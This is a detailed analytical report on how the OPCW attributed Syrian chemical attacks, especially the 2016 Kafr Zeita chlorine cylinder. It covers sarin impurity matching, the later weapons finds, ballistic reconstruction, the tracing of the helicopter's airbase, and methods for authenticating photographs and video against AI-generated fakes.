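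The timing is less exact than this suggests. The two Saraqib photographs show only that the colour changed within a fortnight, so a cylinder from an attack several days earlier might still have looked fresh. Corrosion also depends on moisture. Humidity was between 35% and 42% on the evening of the Kafr Zeita attack, and Saraqib in February was probably damper, so the brass at Kafr Zeita may have kept its colour longer. Linking the cylinder to the Kafr Zeita attack therefore depends largely on the absence of reports of another one. Aircraft were striking the town almost daily in those weeks, but local groups would probably have reported a chlorine attack nearby.

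This second answer also depends on the photographs being genuine, correctly dated and reasonably true in colour. If a critic shows that they are false or misleading, the conclusion fails whatever the laboratory results. The first answer is harder to challenge because it rests on measurements of an object that still exists. Both answers rely on photographs to connect the cylinder with the valley, because the cylinder was not in the OPCW's custody for its first six months.

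A forger in 2016 could have turned grey brass red in a photo with ordinary editing software, without a generative model. Even an honest picture can mislead, because phone cameras adjust colour automatically. The IIT authenticated the Kafr Zeita images, mainly through their location and metadata. The colour is also easier to trust because a forger would have had little reason to fake it. Hardly anyone in 2016 would have thought that the shade of a broken valve mattered, and the IIT commissioned the experiments that established its meaning years later.

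Future cases will not have this protection. Anyone can now read in the fifth report that a freshly exposed valve is red-brown, and an image model can produce a picture of one. Investigators will need to obtain the brass itself as early as possible, or at least pictures from several unconnected people with a colour reference card in the frame. They could also improve on the Saraqib comparison by exposing brass to chlorine under controlled conditions and recording its colour each day at different humidities.

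### Matching sarin to the Syrian stockpile

Chlorine is so widely available that the chemical results from Kafr Zeita do not identify the attacker. Sarin can provide more evidence of its source because it contains impurities and additives that depend on its maker's materials and methods. Some of these remain detectable after the sarin has broken down.

The OPCW obtained samples of Syria's declared chemicals when the country surrendered them for destruction in 2014. For its October 2017 report on Khan Shaykhun, the JIM commissioned a laboratory study that compared samples from the town with a sarin precursor from this stockpile. Several unusual impurities appeared in both. The JIM concluded that the sarin was most likely made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

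The first IIT report, in April 2020, used the same kind of comparison for the two sarin attacks on Ltamenah, days before the Khan Shaykhun attack. The team found that the chemical profile matched sarin from the Syrian government's programme. It combined this with other evidence, including the remains of the bomb, which it identified as an M4000 aerial bomb (quoted in Al-Bab, 2020).

Hexamine is the best-known marker and the easiest to criticise. Syria had declared a stock of it to the OPCW as part of its weapons programme, and laboratories found it in samples from the sarin attacks. But hexamine is also used in resins and camping-stove fuel tablets, and residues of some conventional explosives can contain it, so in a town under constant bombardment, hexamine alone does not prove a sarin attack. It is stronger evidence when found in the same sample as sarin. The impurities from the precursor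 are better evidence, because conventional weapons would not leave them. Abdulghany gives hexamine a larger role, treating it as the technical signature that links Assad's forces to both Ghouta and Ltamenah, and attributes the link to the JIM and the IIT. But the JIM did not investigate Ghouta, because that attack took place before the FFM existed.

A second objection is that someone could have copied the Syrian product, since foreign governments that helped destroy the stockpile had access to it. A copyist would have had to secretly reproduce both the sarin and its impurities in quantity, and no investigation has found evidence that anyone did. Chemical analysis cannot entirely rule out a copy, however, and a state with an advanced laboratory could make one more easily than an armed group could.

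Theft is harder to rule out. If rebels had captured some of the government's precursor or a finished bomb, the sarin would still match the stockpile. To address this possibility, investigators need evidence of who used the weapon, such as the type of bomb, the flight that carried it and the crater. The IIT therefore had good reason not to base its Ltamenah findings on chemistry alone.

Matching samples to the stockpile would not reveal relabelling either, because soil from Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun would contain much the same impurities. To detect relabelling, laboratories would need authentic soil from both places and markers that distinguish one batch from another.

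Critics also fairly object that independent chemists cannot repeat the comparison, because the OPCW controls the stockpile samples. There is some reason to keep the markers secret, since a complete public list would help anyone trying to imitate the Syrian product. One compromise would be to let laboratories chosen by sceptical states, including the designated laboratories in Russia and China, analyse coded portions of the samples.

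### The finds of 2025 and 2026

Assad's government maintained that it had given up all its chemical weapons in 2014. If that were true, somebody else must have made the sarin used in 2017, and a match with the stockpile would have suggested theft or copying. The weapons that inspectors have found since Assad fell make this defence very hard to sustain.

In August 2025 the OPCW took samples from decayed, buried barrels, and its laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of that agent's breakdown products. Inspectors took four more samples in January 2026, which contained a second agent, according to the OPCW's monthly report of May 2026. The report names neither agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, mentions evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site. This may refer to the same barrels.

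According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, the OPCW found undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, including the type of rocket used at Ghouta in 2013, where sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people. Abdulghany says there were more than 70 rockets and bombs, and that inspectors also recovered sarin precursors and hexamine. The OPCW was more cautious in its May report, saying that it had found chemicals and equipment separately from the munitions and was still analysing them. Until it publishes the results, the hexamine find should be treated as an unconfirmed report from Abdulghany, a well-informed critic of the old government.

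These finds could supply reference material for chemical attribution. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that Syria's representative to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, called this the first recovery of such munitions before anyone could use them. Investigators had previously worked mostly with fragments damaged by explosion, fire and rain. An intact bomb still has its original paint and fittings, and any residue inside it would be a far better sample than soil from a crater. If the precursors that Abdulghany describes have the same impurities as the samples from Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah, investigators will have connected those attacks to a hidden part of the programme as well as to the declared stockpile.

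Chemical analysis could also help test whether somebody planted the weapons. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the finds needed careful and depoliticised verification, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. That request is reasonable, whatever its motive. The OPCW can compare any agent or precursor from the new sites with its 2014 samples, which an outsider planting false material would have to match. The comparison would not expose somebody who had found Assad's real weapons and moved them to a more incriminating place. To detect that, investigators need the condition of the site, the documents and the testimony of people who worked there.

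Syria is meanwhile destroying the finds. It added the 42 aerial bombs to its declaration before destroying them in August. SANA cites the OPCW's Director-General as saying that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, and Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) also notes the 12-year gap. On 23 November, Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies, told the Conference in The Hague that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile, again under OPCW verification. He showed the delegates a symbolic piece of it, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

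A piece of metal on display in a conference hall has little value as evidence, so later attributions will depend on what inspectors sampled, measured and photographed before each weapon was gone. In the Security Council, Colombia's delegate similarly urged that suspected sites be secure enough to prevent the loss or alteration of evidence. If the OPCW kept residues and paint from the 42 bombs, laboratories can still examine them in ten years with newer methods, as the IIT did with the Kafr Zeita cylinder.

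### Reference data and probabilities

Chemical forensics uses the composition of a sample to establish where it came from, how it was made or whether it shares a source with another sample. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on the subject, chaired by Anne Bossée. The OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025) covers the group's discussions in Helsinki in June 2025, when it was drafting its final report. Members repeatedly raised the shortage of reference data on chemical warfare agents whose origin is known for certain.

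Anders Nordgaard, a statistician at the Swedish police's National Forensic Centre, explained to the group why this matters. Suppose investigators want to know whether the agents used in attacks A and B have the same origin. The strength of a chemical match is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the origin is the same, divided by its probability if the origins differ:

likelihood ratio = P(match | same origin) ÷ P(match | different origins)

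When two samples match, the odds that they share an origin are the odds assigned beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often samples from the same stock match divided by how often samples from different stocks do. If, hypothetically, 95% of same-stock pairs match and 5% of different-stock pairs do, the ratio is 19. A judge who started at even odds should then move to 19 to 1, and one who started at 1 to 10 should move only to about 2 to 1.

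For sarin, the first percentage is easier to estimate, since laboratories can compare samples from a known stock with one another. Estimating the second would require sarin from many different producers, and very few have ever existed. When investigators call a profile characteristic of the Syrian programme, they rely partly on chemists' understanding of how impurities arise, and only partly on counts of real samples. This is a sound basis for an expert opinion, but it does not yet support a precise figure.

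Nordgaard described two ways of calculating the ratio. One uses the samples' measured features directly. The other first reduces the similarity of two samples to a single score, which loses information but works better for profiles with dozens of compounds. The score is only as reliable as the reference collection it is based on.

The working group therefore discussed a database in two parts. A "knowledge hub" would hold published literature and reference data, and the other part would hold impurity profiles and other markers of particular production routes. Members wanted AI tools to be able to read the database. They also worried about how states would share data, which data to admit, and simple mistakes such as typing errors. Deliberate errors would be worse, because a state could contribute false profiles to weaken a later match against its own weapons or create one against a rival's.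 The OPCW could reduce this risk by admitting only profiles that a second laboratory had confirmed on the physical sample, and by keeping a permanent record of who supplied each entry.

The group also found that the tests laboratories take do not match the questions investigators now ask. Members proposed that the environmental test include optional questions on matching samples and tracing an agent to its precursors. Until these are added, an A grade shows that a laboratory can recognise sarin but gives little indication of whether it can judge if two samples of sarin have the same source.

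One subgroup thought that the OPCW's Secretariat, and perhaps its forensic adviser, should interpret and report the results in consultation with the laboratories. The Secretariat has the wider case file, which helps it ask the right questions. But separate opinions from two laboratories are harder to dismiss than a single opinion from an organisation that Russia already accuses of bias. The Secretariat could publish the unnamed laboratories' conclusions alongside its own interpretation.

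Better methods may eventually separate batches that now look alike. Cornelia Rasmussen of the University of Texas at Austin presented a technique that measures the proportion of carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, at each position in a molecule. The pattern depends on how the molecule formed and could link a breakdown product to the original substance. Her team has applied the technique to medicines, pesticides and other compounds. Members asked how well it would work on complex mixtures, which is an important question because an agent scattered in soil would be mixed with many other substances.

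### Samples that fade

All these methods need something to analyse, and chlorine leaves very little. Witnesses at Kafr Zeita could still smell the gas in some caves several days later, but it then disappeared, and rain washes chloride out of soil. Chlorinated compounds last longer, but bleach also produces many of them, which became central to the dispute over Douma. The chemical case at Kafr Zeita depends almost entirely on a cylinder that somebody recovered and kept. If the cylinder had been scrapped, the IIT would still have had photographs, testimony and medical records, but far less evidence against staging.

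Sermet Sezigen of Turkey's University of Health Sciences told the working group that medical samples from war zones often spoil because local staff lack sampling kits, protective equipment and refrigeration. He recommended collecting hair, dried blood and plasma, which are easy to collect and need no cooling. He also recommended mobile forensic teams and basic training for local health workers. Members suggested adding hair and dried blood to the tests that laboratories take for medical samples.

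They also encouraged research into how the body processes agents from different production routes. Blood tests can currently show that a patient was exposed to sarin, but not where the sarin came from. If traces of the production route survive in the body, hospital blood samples like those from the Khan Shaykhun investigation could also help identify the source.

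## Munition remnants and the reconstruction of delivery

Because the chemical tests could not rule out a release of chlorine on the ground at Kafr Zeita, the IIT had to work out what had broken the cylinder. If the cylinder hit the ground faster than anyone could have thrown or dropped it by hand, an aircraft must have carried it. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace over the town.

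### The cylinder and its cradle

The cylinder is 1.37 metres long and 35 centimetres across. According to its markings, it weighs 90 kilograms empty and holds 160 kilograms of chlorine. Photographs from the morning after the attack show a point of impact on top of a cave and the cylinder lying about 10 metres lower, where it had tumbled.

Most of the damage is at the head. It has a deep semicircular indentation, from which the IIT inferred that a steel disc, or nose cap, had covered the head. The valve snapped off. The cap that screws over the valve was missing, but the thread that holds it was intact, so somebody had removed the cap before the impact. The IIT saw this as a sign of deliberate weaponisation, because an exposed valve breaks more easily. The cap's removal is weak evidence by itself, since anyone who uses such a cylinder has to take the cap off.

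Other photographs show bent steel straps and a fin near the point of impact. The munitions specialist who advised the IIT used photogrammetry, which reconstructs an object's shape from pictures, and concluded that the pieces came from a cradle with three fins. Three witnesses had also described fins, with rough sketches. Fins keep a falling cylinder nose down, which makes the head more likely to break and release the gas.

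These features also count against a launch from the ground. The base of the cylinder shows no sign of a rocket motor. To fire the cylinder with its cradle, a gun would have needed a calibre five to ten times that of modern mobile field artillery, and the IIT found no evidence that anyone had such a weapon.

### Speed and angle of impact

An expert in terminal ballistics, the study of projectile impacts, examined the damage for the IIT. The cylinder bulges only around the nose. In a nose-first impact, the pressure in the liquid chlorine is highest at the nose, so the bulge suggests that the cylinder still held liquid when it hit the ground. An emptied cylinder would probably have deformed differently. The expert thought that reproducing the bulge with explosives, pressurised gas or liquids would be extremely complex, and the IIT ruled out deliberate damage on that basis. The public report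 describes no attempt to reproduce it experimentally.

The expert then simulated impacts on rocky soil. The damage matched an impact at 120 metres per second, about 430 kilometres per hour, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the ground. Earlier simulations by other engineers for the FFM reproduced both the deformation of the cylinder and the shape of the crater, though only "under specific conditions", according to the OPCW's 2022 report on the attack. The two studies support each other but are not fully independent, because the IIT's expert used the FFM's figures for the cylinder's mechanical properties.

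The IIT gives no margin of error for its estimate of 120 metres per second, but its main conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. The valley's ridge is only 20 to 30 metres above its floor, and an object that falls 30 metres lands at about 24 metres per second. Reaching even half the estimated speed would require a fall of more than 180 metres.

A second expert simulated over 40,000 drops to find which combinations of height and speed would produce the estimated impact. The simulations covered heights from 100 to 2,200 metres and aircraft speeds from 10 to 300 metres per second. Three scenarios remained possible: a slow helicopter, a helicopter near its top speed, and an unusually low and slow aeroplane.

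Readers can check these results with school physics. Without air resistance, an object released horizontally at speed v from height h lands with a horizontal speed of v and a vertical speed of √(2gh), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. These two speeds give its total landing speed, √(v² + 2gh), and its angle of descent.

| Scenario | Release | Impact speed without air resistance | Descent angle without air resistance | Simulated descent angle |
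|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow helicopter | 10 m/s at 800 m | 126 m/s | 85° | 85° |
| Fast helicopter | 70 m/s at 550 m | 125 m/s | 56° | 57° |
| Aeroplane | 110 m/s at 150 m | 123 m/s | 26° | 25° |

The speeds are only slightly above the simulated 120 metres per second because air slows a heavy, slender object only a little. The heights are minimums for the helicopters, since a cylinder the crew pushed out by hand would have needed a longer fall to reach the same speed. For the aeroplane, 150 metres is a maximum.

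### Helicopter or aeroplane

The cylinder also had to hit the ground almost squarely. At 85°, it would have done so on fairly level ground, but at 25° it would have needed a steep slope rising in front of it. According to satellite data, the steepest ground near the point of impact sloped at 45°. That is just enough for the aeroplane scenario, provided the aeroplane flew straight towards the rising slope, from north-west to south-east. The IIT states that this does not match any flight path witnesses described. It also cites 20 people who saw or heard a helicopter. The sun had set at 18:16, at least 44 minutes before the attack, so many of them probably relied on sound.

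In one paragraph of the OPCW report, the ground falls away in front of an aircraft coming from the north-west, but in another it rises. The description of the terrain map supports the second version. The OPCW should correct the first, because the comparison with the witnesses' flight paths depends on the direction of the slope.

The published reasoning also omits the ground's sideways tilt, covering only how steeply it rises or falls along the line of flight. A cylinder that falls almost straight down onto a 45° hillside hits it roughly 45° away from perpendicular, whichever way the helicopter was flying. The slow helicopter therefore fits only if the ground at the point of impact was no steeper than about 25°. On a 45° slope, the fast helicopter would have had to fly within about 25° of the north-west to south-east line that the IIT used to exclude the aeroplane.

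The aeroplane scenario still needs the full 45° slope. If the ground was less steep, as it may well have been on top of a cave, that scenario fails and the slow helicopter fits. But the exact slope matters more than the IIT suggests, and satellite data may not capture it. A surveyor could measure it in an afternoon if later bombing has not changed the ground, so a visit might be more useful than the IIT's experts thought.

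The terrain does not rule out every aeroplane either. The IIT's third scenario describes the fastest possible drop, but a propeller-driven transport could fly more slowly. By the same arithmetic, a transport flying at 90 metres per second and a height of about 320 metres would have needed ground rising at about 29° or more, which would have allowed a wider range of directions.

The design of the munition narrows the choice of aircraft further. Jets carry bombs on attachment points under their wings, but the IIT judged that the cylinder's improvised straps could not reliably have withstood the forces of take-off and sharp turns, so the crew must have pushed it out of a cargo bay. Transport aeroplanes with rear ramps also have cargo bays. The IIT excluded them mostly because of the witnesses' accounts and the argument that nobody would have sent such an aircraft on a low, slow flight to drop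 a single cylinder. It then compared the helicopters in use in Syria and concluded that the attacker used an Mi-8/17, a Russian-designed transport model.

Uncertainty about the type of aircraft makes it harder to identify the airbase and the unit. It does not make staging more plausible, because the Syrian opposition had no crewed aircraft.

### From thirteen airbases to one

The IIT had no complete record of the aircraft over Kafr Zeita that evening, so it listed the airbases within range of an Mi-8/17 and eliminated them one by one.

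| Step | Bases left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bases within range | 13 | Maps and the helicopter's technical data |
| Exclude six held by the government's opponents | 7 | Information on who held each base and who had aircraft |
| Exclude Aleppo International Airport | 6 | Military judgement that it was too close to the front line to launch such an attack over 100 km away |
| Exclude Kuweyres and Dabaa, which had no Mi-8/17s | 4 | Satellite images from August to October 2016 |
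| Exclude Khmeimim, Al-Shayrat and T4 | 1 (Hama) | Witnesses, and expert analysis that is not public |

A footnote in the report gives the initial number as 14, but lists only 13 bases.

Outsiders could check the satellite evidence by obtaining archived images of the same bases, which show where helicopters of the right type were but not which one flew. At Hama, 34 kilometres from Kafr Zeita, specialists counted four operational Mi-8/17s on 13 September and five on 5 October. An image from 2 October, the day after the attack, shows two helicopters but is not sharp enough to identify the model.

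The IIT relied mainly on what people told it to choose Hama over the other three bases. At least five of them were spotters on duty around Hama, part of a network that watched aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people of air strikes. The IIT learned that the network there was new and not yet fully operational, which helps explain why no complete log exists but also somewhat weakens the spotters' evidence. Former pilots and military experts contributed further analysis, which outsiders cannot assess.

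The strongest evidence against Hama as the helicopter's departure point is the base's flight records for the day of the attack, which Syria's new authorities gave the IIT in September 2025. They list no Mi-8/17 taking off at a suitable time. The IIT's experts replied that the Syrian military might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but the entry would also be missing if no helicopter had taken off. Investigators could test the experts' explanation by checking Hama's records for 25 March 2017, the day of a chlorine attack on Ltamenah that the IIT also traced to a helicopter from the base. If those records list ordinary flights but not the chemical mission, the experts are probably right.

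The IIT also received recordings, supposedly of the pilot talking to flight control at Hama, but could not verify them. Voice models can now produce such conversations cheaply, so investigators should be at least as cautious with any recording whose source is unknown.

### From the airbase to the unit

The Mi-8/17s at Hama officially belonged to the 255th Squadron of the 63rd Helicopter Brigade. The IIT concluded that the air force had assigned several of them to the Tiger Forces, which were fighting north of the city. It cites documents and at least one witness statement but has published none of them.

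Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria and worked closely with the Tiger Forces. The IIT named the Syrian air force because it found no information that anyone else operated this helicopter. That is weaker evidence than positive identification of the crew, although the Syrian squadron at Hama and the other chlorine attacks that investigators have attributed to Syrian helicopters support the IIT's conclusion.

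The IIT could not establish who gave the order. It understood that the Syrian high command had delegated the authority to use chlorine to operational commanders. It also noted that the army's chief of staff met senior officers, including the Tiger Forces commander, at a command post 28 kilometres from Kafr Zeita on the day of the attack. A similar group of officers met there on the day of the Ltamenah chlorine attack in March 2017. These meetings are suggestive, but generals often visit the front during an offensive, and the IIT could not authenticate the video of the first meeting.

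### Whether the new design counts against staging

The IIT also argues from the cylinder's design that the attack was not staged. As far as it knows, Kafr Zeita was the first attack with a chlorine cylinder in a three-finned cradle. Syrian forces later used much the same design in Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. A forger in October 2016 would probably have copied an earlier government weapon, and could hardly have guessed which design the government would adopt next.

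*Examining the Chlorine Attack in Kafarzita, Hama, October 1st 2016* (2016), an article by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, notes that the same type of cylinder had appeared in chlorine attacks in the Hama region in 2014, including in Kafr Zeita. A forger could therefore have known which cylinder to use, so the argument depends entirely on the cradle. In a post that Al Bawaba reproduced, the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, agrees that the design was new or nearly so, calling the munition "an early example" of what became the Syrian government's most common chemical weapon.

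There are three reasons to be cautious about this argument. Kafr Zeita may only be the first documented use, and a forger could have seen an earlier one that nobody reported. Fins are also an obvious way to make a heavy object fall nose first, so two groups could have added them independently. Finally, the argument assumes that Syrian forces carried out the later attacks. A critic who thinks opposition groups staged all of them could say that the same forgers kept using their design. The argument should therefore persuade only people who accept at least one of the later attributions on other grounds.

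The argument from the design also depends on the date of the photographs. The OPCW received the cylinder on 12 April 2017, 18 days after the Ltamenah attack, when the design was no longer new, and it knows the cradle only from photographs and witnesses. If somebody had taken or fabricated the picture of the fin after March 2017, the argument would fail. The IIT authenticated the photographs and dated them to 2 October 2016. Given that date, the design makes staging considerably less likely, but it is supporting evidence, much weaker than the speed of the impact.

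### The corrigendum on the markings

The markings stamped into the cylinder's head include "CL2", a serial number, a manufacturing date of April 2001 and the names of two Chinese companies, Norinco and Changzhou Aircraft Manufacturing. In January 2026 the IIT wrote that the markings showed the cylinder had been made to store chlorine. On 31 March the OPCW issued a formal correction that added a note to the table of markings. According to the note, such cylinders have multiple uses, and the markings serve only as a description and are not meant to indicate the cylinder's origin or content.

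The OPCW gave no reason for the change. Earlier that month, its Executive Council had discussed the IIT's work, and China was one of five delegations that spoke after the Secretariat circulated the Kafr Zeita report, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). In the *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2026), Shen argued that the IIT's power to attribute attacks goes beyond the Convention, but he did not mention the cylinder. China may have asked for the correction, but neither document contains evidence of this.

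The correction changes little about the finding. The IIT has chemical tests to show that the cylinder held chlorine, and a factory stamp from 2001 could not prove what was inside 15 years later. A Chinese manufacturer's name also doesn't indicate who dropped the cylinder. However, the OPCW left the main text unchanged, and one passage still treats the markings as an indication of the contents, so the report is now inconsistent. Someone could quote the note alone to make it sound as if the OPCW had withdrawn its finding on chlorine.

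If the manufacturer or an importer kept sales records, investigators might still be able to use the serial number to trace the cylinder to a buyer in Syria. The public report does not mention any attempt to do so.

### What the simulations depend on

The 40,000 simulated drops show which heights and speeds fit the estimated impact, but not whether that estimate is right or the evidence behind it is genuine. At Kafr Zeita the most important input was a physical object that specialists could measure. Information about the point of impact and the cradle came from photographs, and the slope came from satellite data.

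The marking on the cylinder gives a design wall thickness of 3.05 millimetres, but the IIT measured about 6. The marked weight supports the measurement, because a steel shell of this size would weigh about 70 kilograms at 6 millimetres, before adding the foot ring, neck and valve, but only about 36 at 3.05. Investigators who had only a photograph of the markings might have modelled a wall half as thick as the real one. Thinner steel bulges more easily, so they would probably have underestimated the impact speed, and the simulation would not have revealed the mistake.

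In many cases, investigators have only pictures. A fabricated photograph of a dented cylinder in a crater would supply all the measurements a model needs and give a result as precise as one from a real cylinder, but that result would be worthless however many simulations the experts ran. Genuine pictures can also mislead, for example if someone moved the cylinder before the photographer arrived.

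Recovering the object itself is the best protection, as it is with the colour of the valve. Investigators can also test the model against real-world trials. The IIT considered trials in which people dropped similar cylinders, but it did not publish the results.

Outsiders can check the calculation above, which converts 120 metres per second to a height, but they cannot check how the OPCW derived that speed from the dent, because it keeps the simulation files private. The OPCW could publish a three-dimensional scan of the cylinder, the properties of the steel and the terrain data without endangering any witness. Engineers in a state that doubts the finding could then run their own simulations.

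## Authenticating video and photographs

Several of the IIT's conclusions about Kafr Zeita, such as how recently chlorine had touched the brass valve, are based on photographs. The team verified the photographs partly through geolocation (matching an image to a place on the map), and hired a specialist in geolocation and open-source research.

Synthetic evidence is not known to have misled any official investigation of a chemical attack. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) looked for signs of staging until the final stages of its work on Kafr Zeita, and found no reliable footage, satellite image or intercepted message that indicated it. This record is only partly reassuring, because the attacks that the IIT has attributed predate convincing video models, and a successful forgery would not have been recorded as one.

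### What generative models can produce

By late 2026, a person with no technical training can describe a scene in a sentence and receive a realistic clip of it within minutes, and some models add matching sound. In August 2025, Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates surroundings that a user can move through. These stay consistent for a few minutes, so the same imaginary street can appear from several angles. Image models can also alter a real satellite picture to show craters and burnt-out buildings.

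Fakes that begin with a genuine picture are a bigger problem for investigators. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and the generators invented what happened next. Each fake therefore opens on a real scene. Other tools keep most of a genuine video and change part of it. The test collection in *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) includes videos in which a model replaced a person, changed the lighting or continued a real recording past its last frame. Similar editing could add a yellow-green cloud to genuine footage of a conventional air strike.

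### Fakes in the 2026 Iran war

AI-generated videos and images spread widely during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began at the end of February 2026. The New York Times identified more than 110 of them in two weeks, according to The Decoder. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that AI-generated footage and fabricated satellite images had drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*.

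Fake satellite images matter more to investigators than other fakes because investigators have usually used satellite images to check all other evidence. Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted a "before vs. after" pair that supposedly showed destroyed American radar equipment in Qatar. NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War* explains that someone had used AI to alter a Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain. By the end of March, DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) had called satellite imagery a key battleground in the information war.

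Other fakes showed victims. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, identified an image of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school as fake because it contained duplicated elements. A fake picture of a strike does not show that no strike happened, but the accused side can cite it to dispute the strike.

Much of the false material was old. One video said to show an Iranian strike on an American base in Saudi Arabia showed a July 2024 Israeli strike on the port of Hudaydah in Yemen. The charity Full Fact recognised a UNICEF marking on a roof and matched the scene to satellite images. Siddharth Yadav, a fellow at the think tank ORF Middle East, lists this case alongside several AI fakes. Fact-checkers published a first correction of each of these images and videos within about one to three days. That was too slow for the public because the fakes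 had already spread, but chemical weapons investigators usually have months.

People also rejected genuine pictures. While false reports circulated that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, online commentators called footage of him at press conferences a deepfake. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* observed the same pattern five days into the war, and PolitiFact warned readers about false accusations of AI use. Researchers call the advantage a guilty party gains from such doubts the liar's dividend.

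### Establishing the place and the time

To geolocate an image, an investigator lists the fixed features it shows, such as a minaret, a ridge line or the angle between two roads, and looks for the same arrangement in maps, satellite images or other people's pictures. A good match is strong evidence that the camera was there, because few places share the same combination.

Geolocation can fail in three ways. Close-ups and interiors contain little to match, and much footage of chemical attacks shows patients in hospital rooms. Geolocation does not establish when footage was filmed, so old footage of the right town can match. A fake made from a real photograph shows the real landscape, so a match does not show that the event took place. Investigators can still examine what the original photograph did not contain. When the camera turns, the model has to generate the buildings beyond the edge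 of the photograph, and investigators can compare them with the real street. They can also check for damage that appeared on a known date.

Shadows help to date an image. The length of a shadow gives the height of the sun:

tan(sun's elevation) = height of object ÷ length of shadow

At midday on 2 October, the day after the attack at Kafr Zeita, the sun there is about 51° above the horizon, so a two-metre post casts a shadow about 1.6 metres long. An investigator can use the shadow to work out the time of day from the date, or a date from the time.

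But the sun follows almost the same path around 10 March, and again every year, so investigators cannot tell 2016 from 2015 by a shadow. Measuring the midday shadow 5% too long also moves the estimated date by about four days in early October and by as much as three weeks near the solstices, when the sun's height hardly changes from day to day. Many attacks happen after dark. The cylinder at Kafr Zeita fell after sunset, so only the pictures from the next morning have shadows to measure.

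Weather narrows the date further. Wet ground, cloud cover and the direction of smoke drift should agree with weather records, and the IIT obtained its weather assessments from separate sources. In dry months, though, one day in northern Syria looks much like the next, and a careful forger can look up the same records. Current generators tend to produce plausible light without being given the date, so checking shadows works best against old or relabelled footage and against people who did not expect anyone to measure the shadows.

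### Metadata and camera noise

Metadata is easy to change, and social media platforms usually remove it, so the metadata in a single file is weak evidence of whether the file is authentic. The memory card is more useful because it may also hold pictures that the witness took before and after the attack, numbered in sequence and including unrelated scenes such as a family lunch. Fabricating a consistent set of pictures is much more work than fabricating one clip, though generative models have made it easier.

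Camera noise can link a picture to a particular device. The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in every image. A laboratory that has the phone can take reference pictures with it, extract the pattern and look for it in the disputed file. If the pattern is there, the phone probably took the picture. Failing to find it is less conclusive, because compression, cropping and video stabilization all weaken the pattern.

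Investigators usually receive copies of a video that several platforms have each recompressed. Liu and colleagues compared a real frame with a generated one before and after 20 rounds of simulated reposting. Before reposting, the generated frame had faint stray edges in smooth areas such as sky and smoke. Afterwards, the noise in the two frames was nearly indistinguishable. Reposting therefore removes evidence that could expose a fake or support a genuine recording, so investigators have good reason to ask for the original phone or memory card.

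A skilled forger could copy a camera's noise pattern into a generated image. A forger can also film a screen with a real camera, so that the noise is authentic but the scene is not. To detect this, specialists look for reflections, flicker and the screen's pixel grid, but compression can hide these signs.

### Other recordings and satellite images

If several people filmed an event from different places, their recordings have to agree on the position of the smoke, the order of events and the sounds. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so a bang that follows a flash by three seconds came from roughly a kilometre away. Distances from two known places narrow the source to at most two points on the ground. A forger has to make every recording consistent with all the others, and with any that strangers publish later.

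Agreement between recordings of an attack is good evidence only if the recordings are independent. Volunteers from one media office may share files and captions, and one forger can run several accounts. Posting behaviour sometimes exposes coordination. During the Iran war, the security firm Cyabra traced a set of AI-generated videos to a coordinated campaign by noticing synchronised posts and identical clusters of hashtags. Models that keep a scene consistent from several angles will make agreement between recordings weaker evidence, so investigators will have to put more effort into establishing who filmed what and interviewing those people separately.

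Chemical attacks tend to leave few recordings. A chlorine cylinder makes a much smaller explosion than a bomb, the cloud may disperse within minutes, and people nearby run or help the injured instead of filming.

Satellite images come from companies and governments that have no link to the witnesses. The safest procedure is to order the image from the provider's own archive, rather than use a copy from social media, and then check it against a second provider's image. Vantor, an American satellite company, helped expose fakes during the Iran war with its own images of the same places, according to an AFP story in Dawn. Since each provider keeps dated archives, a forger would need to alter both.

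Access to satellite images is limited. According to The Decoder, the American provider Planet Labs lengthened the delay on its images of the region from four days to two weeks during the war, which left fakes unchecked for longer. Satellites also pass at fixed times and clouds can block their view, so they will almost never capture a short-lived gas cloud. For chemical attacks, satellite images mostly confirm surrounding facts, such as a new crater or a helicopter at an airbase.

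### Automated detectors

Detection software looks for traces that generators leave in pixels, unnatural changes between frames, or events that make no sense. It scores above 97% on older test collections, but two studies from 2026 tested it under conditions closer to those of an investigation and found much worse results.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake. They compressed every video the way six social media and messaging platforms do, simulating one to 20 reposts, and removed the metadata. They set each detector to flag only 1% of real videos as fake, an appropriate limit when an error could mean accusing a witness of fraud. The best detector, WaveRep, identified 14.1% of the fakes.

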